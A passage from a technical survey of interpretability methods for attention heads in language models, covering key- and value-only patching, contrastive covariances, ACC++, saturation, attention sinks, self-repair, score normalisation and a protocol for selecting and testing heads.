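Attributions also explain scores rather than attention weights, which depend on the scores at every position. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the other positions by hand but have no automatic way to find which competing positions matter. The error term also sometimes obscures where a feature came from. In a multiple-choice question, they found that a "correct answer" feature guided attention, but they couldn't fully trace how the model computed the feature.

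### Contrastive covariances

A simpler method, which needs no trained dictionary, comes from a February 2026 preprint by Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. The experimenter chooses a feature and collects queries together with two kinds of keys. Keys marked + match the query in that feature and keys marked − don't, while everything else stays the same as far as possible. The difference between the average products of queries and keys isolates the feature:

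$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid +] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid -]$$

A singular value decomposition then splits $\Delta C$ into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, ordered by strength. The number of strong pairs shows how many dimensions the feature uses.

Lee and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, using prompts containing a list of nine objects in labelled boxes and a question about where one object was. A head can find the right box by the object's name or its place in the list. Information about order usually took up two or three dimensions, and information about the name usually took up nine or ten.

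To test these subspaces, Lee and colleagues exchanged only the relevant part of the keys for the right box and another box. If $P$ projects a key onto the chosen subspace, the new key for the right box is

$$\tilde k = k + P(k_{\text{other}} - k)$$

Swapping the order part or the name part moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. A partial swap is informative because it can fail to move attention, whereas swapping the two keys completely, after any rotation, would swap their attention weights exactly, whatever the keys encoded.

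Some attention usually didn't move, so the heads must use features that the method didn't isolate. In artificial tasks with known features, the method recovered the right number of dimensions only when the head had room for all of them. Otherwise, the features overlapped and the estimates were wrong. The experimenter also has to know in advance which feature to look for. Lee and colleagues measured where attention moved, so it would take a further test to show whether the model's answer changes too.

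### ACC++ and the indirect-object circuit revisited

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) presents ACC++, a method for finding a feature and its origin together. It starts from a head that attends strongly to some position and splits the head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions by singular value decomposition. A candidate signal is what one earlier component wrote along one of these directions. ACC++ ranks the candidates by their estimated contribution to the attention weight, then removes them one by one, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. It then repeats the process for the components that wrote the removed signals.

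The whole trace takes one forward pass and no donor prompt, so Franco and colleagues could trace each prompt separately. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for the Mary-and-John task fell into two groups according to which name came first. Head 9.9, which copies names, was active in both groups but received different signals in each. Averaging over both orders, as Wang and colleagues did, hides this difference, and patching head 9.9's output wouldn't reveal it either.

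One example begins "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden" and continues with Jack giving something away. ACC++ identified four heads that write a signal at "Kelly", automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". The S-Inhibition head 8.6 writes the same feature at the last token, and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. When the correct name came first, the signals were more general cues about sentence structure.

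If this is correct, the keys of the name-copying heads matter more than Wang and colleagues assumed when they set them aside. But ACC++ counts a signal as causal if removing it lowers one head's attention weight in a calculation, which doesn't guarantee any change in the model's answer. Franco and colleagues also removed sets of signals during the task and report that this often affected performance. The labels are less certain, since a language model wrote and judged them. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the labels passed a statistical test against random contexts, compared with only 31% in Gemma-2-2B. ACC++ also can't trace a signal back through an MLP, and it explains attention rather than the content of values.

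A key-only patch could test the account of head 9.9. It would replace only the head's key for "Kelly", using the key from a donor prompt that begins "Then, Kelly and Jack went to the garden". If the head relies on "Kelly" being the second name, it should attend to that token less. GPT-2 adds position information to each token's embedding, so the experiment would also need a control donor in which "Kelly" is at the same earlier position but is still the second name.

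## Comparing patch effects across heads

The effect of patching a head depends on the head's importance, but also on how concentrated its attention was, how far the donor's keys or values differed from the recipient's, and how later layers processed the change. Two heads that contribute equally to an answer can therefore have very different patch effects, so ranking heads by effect size doesn't necessarily rank them by importance.

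### Saturated attention

Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens whose scores differ by $g$. The token with the higher score gets a weight of

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

In two heads that each attend to two tokens, a donor key lowers the higher-scoring token's score by 2. If that token's score was 1 above the other's, its attention weight falls from 0.731 to 0.269. If it was 8 above, the weight falls only from 0.9997 to 0.9975. The score changes by the same amount, but the first change in weight is more than 200 times the second. If the two heads have similar value vectors, the changes in their outputs differ by about the same factor.

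The small effect at a gap of 8 is real, because this donor hardly changed what the head read. But the head still depends on its keys. Its attention is so concentrated at this gap that it is saturated, and a donor key that lowered the score by 16 would have reversed the attention pattern.

One remedy is to compare heads by the log-odds of the attention weight, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. When a patch changes a single key, the log-odds change by exactly as much as the score, which is −2 in both cases above. Log-odds describe only the attention, so the experimenter still needs to measure the answer. Another remedy is to use a donor that exchanges the two tokens' scores, as in the example with Ann's and Bob's records. This turns a score gap of $g$ into $-g$, so it redirects saturated heads too.

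Saturation causes a second problem when researchers estimate patch effects from gradients. At a gap of 8, the slope of the attention weight is about 0.0003, so a linear estimate for a score change of 16 is 0.005, while the real change is 0.999. In an early treatment of this failure, Kramár and colleagues (2024) found that many of the keys and queries that gradient estimates ranked far too low in the language model Pythia-12B had large changes in attention weight. Recomputing the softmax corrected most of these errors on the prompt pair they plotted, and doing so for all keys and queries took less compute than two ordinary runs of the model.

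A newer method, GIM, changes the gradient instead. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which compares ways of tracing a model's output to its parts, GIM raises the softmax temperature when it computes gradients. The listed temperature of 2 halves the scores and raises the estimate in the example above from 0.005 to about 0.14, which is still far too low but large enough to notice. However, GIM then overestimates the effect of small score changes. For a change of 2 at the same gap, the estimate is about eight times the real effect.

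*Whose Effect Is It?* gives a rule of thumb for the opposite case, in which a token starts with a small weight $\alpha$. The weight becomes large only after the token's score rises by about $\ln(1/\alpha)$, or roughly 8 for a weight of 0.0003. The study finds that a trained intervention can raise the score this much where an ordinary patch does not. In its measurements, freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of the effect of patching whole residual vectors. Saturation may partly explain this, but two prompts with similar attention patterns would give the same result.

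### Unequal changes in the keys and values

Even without saturation, a donor prompt rarely changes every head by the same amount. Suppose two heads write in the same direction and have the same attention weights. If the donor's values differ from the recipient's by 1 in the first head and by 3 in the second, the second head's value-only patch has three times the effect. Ranking heads by patch effect therefore partly reflects the choice of donor.

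Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat every intervention as a dose. They put the unpatched activation at +1, the activation from a prompt with the opposite answer at −1, and the midpoint at 0. Setting an activation to zero can land anywhere on this scale:

| Recipient's activation | Donor's activation | Dose after zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −3 |

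Zeroing can move one head's activation half as far as a donor patch would and another's twice as far, so a ranking based on zeroing mixes weak and strong interventions. A donor patch moves every activation one full step, from +1 to −1, but the absolute size of that step still differs between heads.

The experimenter should report the size of the change each patch makes alongside its effect. For a value-only patch, the size is the length of $W_O \sum_j A_{ij}(v'_j - v_j)$. For a key-only patch, it is the size of the change in the attention scores after subtracting any shift shared by all positions.

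The raw effect of a patch measures how much of the difference between the two prompts passes through the head. Dividing it by the size of the change measures how sensitive the answer is to a given change in the head. The answer may be sensitive to a head whose values barely differ between the prompts, even though that head is irrelevant to the comparison. Division is also safer for values than for keys, because the head's output changes in proportion to the size of the change only when values are patched.

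### Attention sinks

Some heads direct most of their attention to the same token from nearly every reading position. In language models, this token, called an attention sink, is often the first one in the text. A head can put a high weight on it without copying much from it.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of attention sink whose attention weights look alike. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head must attend somewhere even when it has nothing to add. In one kind, the sink's value is close to zero, so the head can attend to it without changing the residual stream. The other kind, a broadcast sink, has a value of ordinary size and adds nearly the same vector at many positions.

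Both kinds of sink appeared in DINOv2-G, a large image transformer. The value vectors of weak-value sinks were less than a fifth as long as ordinary ones. Setting these vectors to zero hardly changed the model's final representations, but replacing them with ordinary value vectors or removing attention to the sink disrupted those representations. Removing a broadcast sink's contribution also had a clear effect. These interventions were on image models, so sinks in language models need to be tested separately.

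An attention sink can make the effects of key and value patches very different. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a sink whose value is 0 and 0.1 to a name whose value is 2, so its output is 0.2. Replacing the sink's value with another value near zero barely changes the output, despite the weight of 0.9. But a key-only patch that divides the attention equally raises the output to 1. The head would rank high by key effect even though it contributed little to the unpatched run.

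If both prompts start with the same token, a left-to-right model computes the same key and value for that token in both runs, so patching them has no effect. The sink still influences patches at other positions, because it leaves those positions with small attention weights, which limits the effect of patching their values, and a donor key there has to overcome the sink's higher score. To find such heads, an experimenter can multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector after multiplication by the output matrix, $A_{ij}\lVert W_O v_j\rVert$. In the example, this product is zero for the sink and positive for the name.

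### Heads that share keys and values

*A Implies B* (2024) studied Gemma-2-9B, where each key-value group has two query heads, so it was difficult to assign a key or value effect to one head. The prompts give rules such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", then some facts, and the model has to give the truth value of one letter.

The study patched queries, keys and values separately. When the donor prompt asked about a different letter, patching the queries of head 19.11 (head 11 in layer 19) had a large effect, as did patching the values of head 23.6, but patching keys had almost none. When the donor prompt listed the rules in the opposite order, patching the keys at the rules mattered, and one of the strongest effects came from key-value group 5 in layer 19. Query heads 10 and 11 share that group, so the key patch alone cannot separate their contributions. The study attributes the effect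 to head 11, which attends to the relevant rule and had already shown a large effect when its queries were patched.

Another strong key effect came from group 6 in layer 23, which serves query heads 12 and 13. Group 6 is easy to confuse with query head 23.6, which had the large value effect. The group does not serve that head, so its key effect is not evidence about head 23.6.

Patching the keys or values of one query head at a time avoids the ambiguity, but other heads in the group can then mask the effect. Suppose two heads in a group attend to the same name and copy it to the same position, and one copy is enough for later layers. If we patch donor values into one head, the other still uses the recipient's value and copies the original name. Each head therefore appears unimportant when patched alone, although changing the value they share would change the answer.

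Patching the heads in a group both together and separately helps show how they interact. A large group effect with small separate effects suggests that the heads duplicate each other, while the reverse pattern suggests that they oppose each other. Rankings should also compare units of the same size, because a group of four heads in one model is not equivalent to a single head in another.

### Self-repair and counterweights

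Masking can also happen between layers. The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small are an example of self-repair, in which later components partly compensate for what a patch removes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same behaviour for whole attention layers during factual recall, where knocking out one layer increased the effect of another.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual heads in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of text. It compared each head's direct effect on the logit with the change in the logit when the head's output was replaced with one from another text. If a head directly adds 1 to the logit but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.6, the rest of the model has made up 0.4. Ranked by patch effect, this head would fall below one that adds 0.7 and has no backup. Many heads in later layers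 showed self-repair, though it was imperfect.

The usual explanation is that other components respond to the damage. In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues proposed that many of these components were already opposing the signal before it was removed. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers changed these neurons' activations in steps and measured how the contributions of later components changed.

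Sixty-eight of the 81 later components changed in proportion to the dose. Fifty-two of these opposed the main signal in the unedited model and opposed it less as the signal weakened. A component that switches on only after damage would instead stay constant at first and then rise. Lines fitted to the responses at three doses predicted the responses at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

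If this explanation is right, the head writes 1 and a counterweight subtracts 0.4 in the ordinary run too, so the total effect of 0.6 is the head's net contribution and doesn't understate its importance. The 1 is the right value for ranking heads by what they write, and the 0.6 for ranking them by what difference they make.

The evidence comes mainly from MLP neurons rather than key or value patches. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because their outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The relation was also linear only between the two natural activations, and the response flattened beyond them. In GPT-2 small's Mary-and-John circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. The other three did not follow it, so there may be different kinds of self-repair.

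*HydraHead* measures a head's direct effect much as path patching does, by holding every later attention output at its unpatched value. This removes compensation by later heads but also any real contribution that passes through them, so the direct effect is best reported alongside the ordinary effect. Measuring the effect of redundant heads requires patching them together.

### Early and late layers

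Depth affects how heads rank by patch effect because an early head has more layers after it. Those layers can amplify a small change, spread it to other positions or cancel it. A head in the last layer affects the answer almost directly, so an early head and a late head can have similar total effects for different reasons.

Kramár and colleagues found extreme cases of cancellation among MLP components in Pythia. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so the indirect paths must have cancelled most of it. Gradient estimates had badly underestimated both, because a small error in one of two large opposing effects can exceed the difference between them. They addressed this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates.

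The layer where patching or ablation has the largest effect can also depend on which test is used. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables. Among the heads numbered 2 in each layer, ablation had its largest effect in layer 0, but patching in clean values had its largest effect in layer 6. Within layer 0, heads 0 and 2 concentrated their attention to almost the same degree, but only head 2 had a large ablation effect. Ranking the heads by how sharp their attention was, or by a single type of intervention, would have been unreliable.

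Comparing heads within a layer removes some of these differences. When a comparison has to cross layers, it should include both direct and total effects, and the random controls should come from the same layers as the selected heads.

### Restoring and disturbing can favour different heads

Restoring heads in a corrupted run and disturbing them in an intact one can identify different heads, as the discussion of backup heads showed, so a ranking from one test may not predict the results of the other. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) ranked heads by the estimated benefit of restoring each one in a corrupted run. It then removed increasingly large sets of them while running intact prompts, and based its claims about behaviour on those removals.

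*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) treats transfer as a separate test from removal and restoration. Removing a head can damage the answer, and restoring the same prompt's activations can repair it, but neither result shows that activations from another prompt would transfer that prompt's computation. Key-only and value-only patches from a different prompt test transfer, so their effects do not belong in the same ranking as the damage from removing a head.

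One response is to score a set of heads on both removal and donor patching. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, an October 2026 preprint by Li, Khargonekar and Shen, does this mainly with Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers with 16 heads each. Every prompt contained 200 letters, each a B or a C, followed by 50 copies of A and a request for one of two words, "various" or "successful", neither of which was correct. Li et al. measured how the logit difference between the two words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150.

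They called this change the count effect and measured it for four arrangements of the letters. At the final position, they zeroed the outputs of a set of heads to see how much of the count effect disappeared. Separately, they replaced those outputs with averages from prompts with the other count, in both directions. If $\Delta$ is the count effect, $\Delta_{\text{zeroed}}$ is what remains after zeroing, and $\Gamma$ is the change that patching produces, the two scores are

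$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{zeroed}}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{match} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

A perfect score is 1. Unlike recovery, match penalises overshooting, so a patch that reproduces 130% of the difference has a match of 0.70.

### Choosing heads as a set in Pythia-410M

To choose the heads, Li and colleagues first ranked all 384 by how much their direct contributions to the logit difference changed with the count. They tested the top 192 individually and kept 48. From these they built a set one head at a time, always adding the head that most improved the average of removal and match for the whole set, up to a limit of 12. The table compares the results with those for random heads from the same layers:

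| Arrangement | Count effect (logits) | Heads chosen | Removal | Match | Random heads: removal | Random heads: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.239 | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 | 0.020 | 0.048 |
| All Cs first | 1.965 | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 | 0.043 | 0.075 |
| Alternating | 1.659 | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 | 0.061 | 0.051 |
| Shuffled | 3.184 | About 7 | 0.866 | 0.823 | 0.069 | 0.061 |

The random heads' match covers one patching direction, while the chosen heads' match averages both. The gap between the two matches is much too large for this difference to explain.

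When all the Cs came first, the best single head removed 14% of the count effect, and the set of 12 heads removed 66%. Sets of the same size were weaker when heads were ranked by their individual patch effects. The sum of removal and match fell from 1.414 to 1.285 for this arrangement and from 1.689 to 1.520 for shuffled letters. Part of the difference may come from how the heads were chosen, since the single-head ranking used patching in one direction and ignored removal.

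Later tests gave more direct evidence that head effects aren't additive. Adding another head lowered the combined score in 17% to 31% of the cases examined. Heads can also have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, as three heads did in the split-word experiment.

The weighting of the two tests also changed which heads were selected, which a single list of the most important heads would not show. Selecting for removal alone gave an average removal of 0.890 and a match of 0.645. Selecting for match alone gave a removal of 0.725 and a match of 0.895, and equal weighting gave 0.836 and 0.868.

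After selecting heads, Li and colleagues patched the attention weights and the value side separately in some of them. The value-side patch had the higher match score when all the Bs came first (0.88 against 0.35 for the weight patch), when the letters alternated (0.92 against 0.12), and when they were shuffled (0.85 against 0.18). When all the Cs came first, the weight patch scored higher (0.72 against 0.61). None of these is a key-only result. Each score measures closeness to the full effect rather than a share of a total, and the interaction term can make both scores high.

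Heads chosen on letter prompts also had some effect on a task in ordinary language. Li and colleagues gave the model 16 short reports about which of two states held, and asked whether one state had more support than the other. It answered 77.2% of the questions correctly. Zeroing eight heads chosen only on yes-or-no letter prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. Zeroing eight heads chosen on the language task lowered it by 15.2 points. The experiment doesn't show whether the heads chosen on letter prompts process evidence or merely help the model write "yes" and "no".

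In three of the four arrangements behind the main results, all prompts with a given count were identical, so getting the same heads in all five runs doesn't show whether other prompts would give the same heads. For shuffled letters, two of the sets contained nine different heads in total, and only five were in both. Other groups have not yet replicated the study.

### Small denominators

The count effects in the same study range from 0.239 to 3.184 logits, so the normalised scores are hard to compare. A stray effect of 0.05 logits changes the normalised score by 0.21 at the low end and by 0.016 at the high end. Li and colleagues prove more generally that the error in predicting a normalised score from the heads' direct contributions can be as large as the intervention error divided by the count effect.

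Converting the separate weight and value-side scores back to logits changes the picture:

| Arrangement | Weight match | Value-side match | Difference in match | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| All Cs first | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The gap between 0.35 and 0.88 represents a smaller difference in the model's output than the gap between 0.72 and 0.61, although it looks decisive. The original experiments also ran in bfloat16, whose rounding error can be a large fraction of 0.13 logits.

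Negative scores need the same conversion. Patching the heads chosen for alternating letters gave a match of −0.47 when all the Bs came first, so the patch left an error of about 0.35 logits, larger than the whole effect of 0.239 logits. The result is poor, but the same error with shuffled letters would have given a match of 0.89.

Averaging ratios over prompt pairs makes the problem worse. Suppose that in nine pairs the donor and recipient differ by 4 logits and a patch shifts the answer by 1, a recovery of 25%. In a tenth pair they differ by 0.1 and the patch shifts the answer by 0.5, a recovery of 500%. The mean recovery is 72.5%. Dividing the average shift by the average difference gives 26%, which is close to the recovery in nine of the ten pairs. Researchers can also set a minimum difference in advance and exclude pairs below it, provided they report how many they excluded.

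### A protocol for selecting and testing heads

Selecting heads from a long list creates a further bias. Suppose none of 1,152 heads has any effect, but noise gives their measured averages a standard deviation of 0.1 logits. The highest would still be about 0.33 on average. On new prompts it would fall back to zero. Gandikota and colleagues guarded against this by using separate prompts for ranking heads, choosing how many to keep and reporting the result. Their design, with additions from the other studies, gives a usable procedure:

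1. **Rank the heads on discovery pairs.** Gandikota and colleagues patched all 1,152 heads one at a time on 200 pairs. If that takes too many runs, gradients can supply a first ranking, as long as the softmax is recomputed for keys and queries and real patches check the leading candidates. The ranking should keep the average of the signed effects and the average of their sizes. A head that adds 1 logit on half the pairs and subtracts 1 on the rest has a signed average of zero.

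2. **Fix the size of the set on validation pairs.** Gandikota and colleagues patched the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 heads together on 100 new pairs. Joint patches at this stage catch some of the overlap between heads that a ranking misses. Where heads strongly back each other up, building the set one head at a time, as Li and colleagues did, is worth the extra runs.

3. **Report the result on held-out pairs.** The 500 pairs in the panel study had no part in ranking the heads or choosing their number. Held-out pairs have to be different prompts, because running the same prompt again adds no information about others.

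4. **Compare with random heads from the same layers.** The random set should have the same number of heads in each layer, and one draw is not enough. Li and colleagues used 120 draws for each run. They also tried the heads with the largest outputs in the selected layers. These had combined removal and match scores of 0.45 to 0.61, compared with 1.41 to 1.88 for the chosen sets, so large outputs alone didn't explain the result. For grouped-query models, the random draw should consist of whole groups if the patch changes whole groups.

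5. **Look for heads that the search missed.** Kramár and colleagues set aside the components with large effects and patched random subsets of the rest. A substantial joint effect among the remaining heads means that the ranking has overlooked something, such as redundant heads with small separate effects.

6. **Give raw effects beside ratios.** For each patch, the report should include the two unpatched logit differences, the patched one, the recovery and the spread over prompts. For key-only patches, it should add the original attention weights and the change in scores. For value-only patches, it should add the size of the change in the head's output. A reader can then tell a weak effect from a weak donor, and a high recovery from a small denominator.
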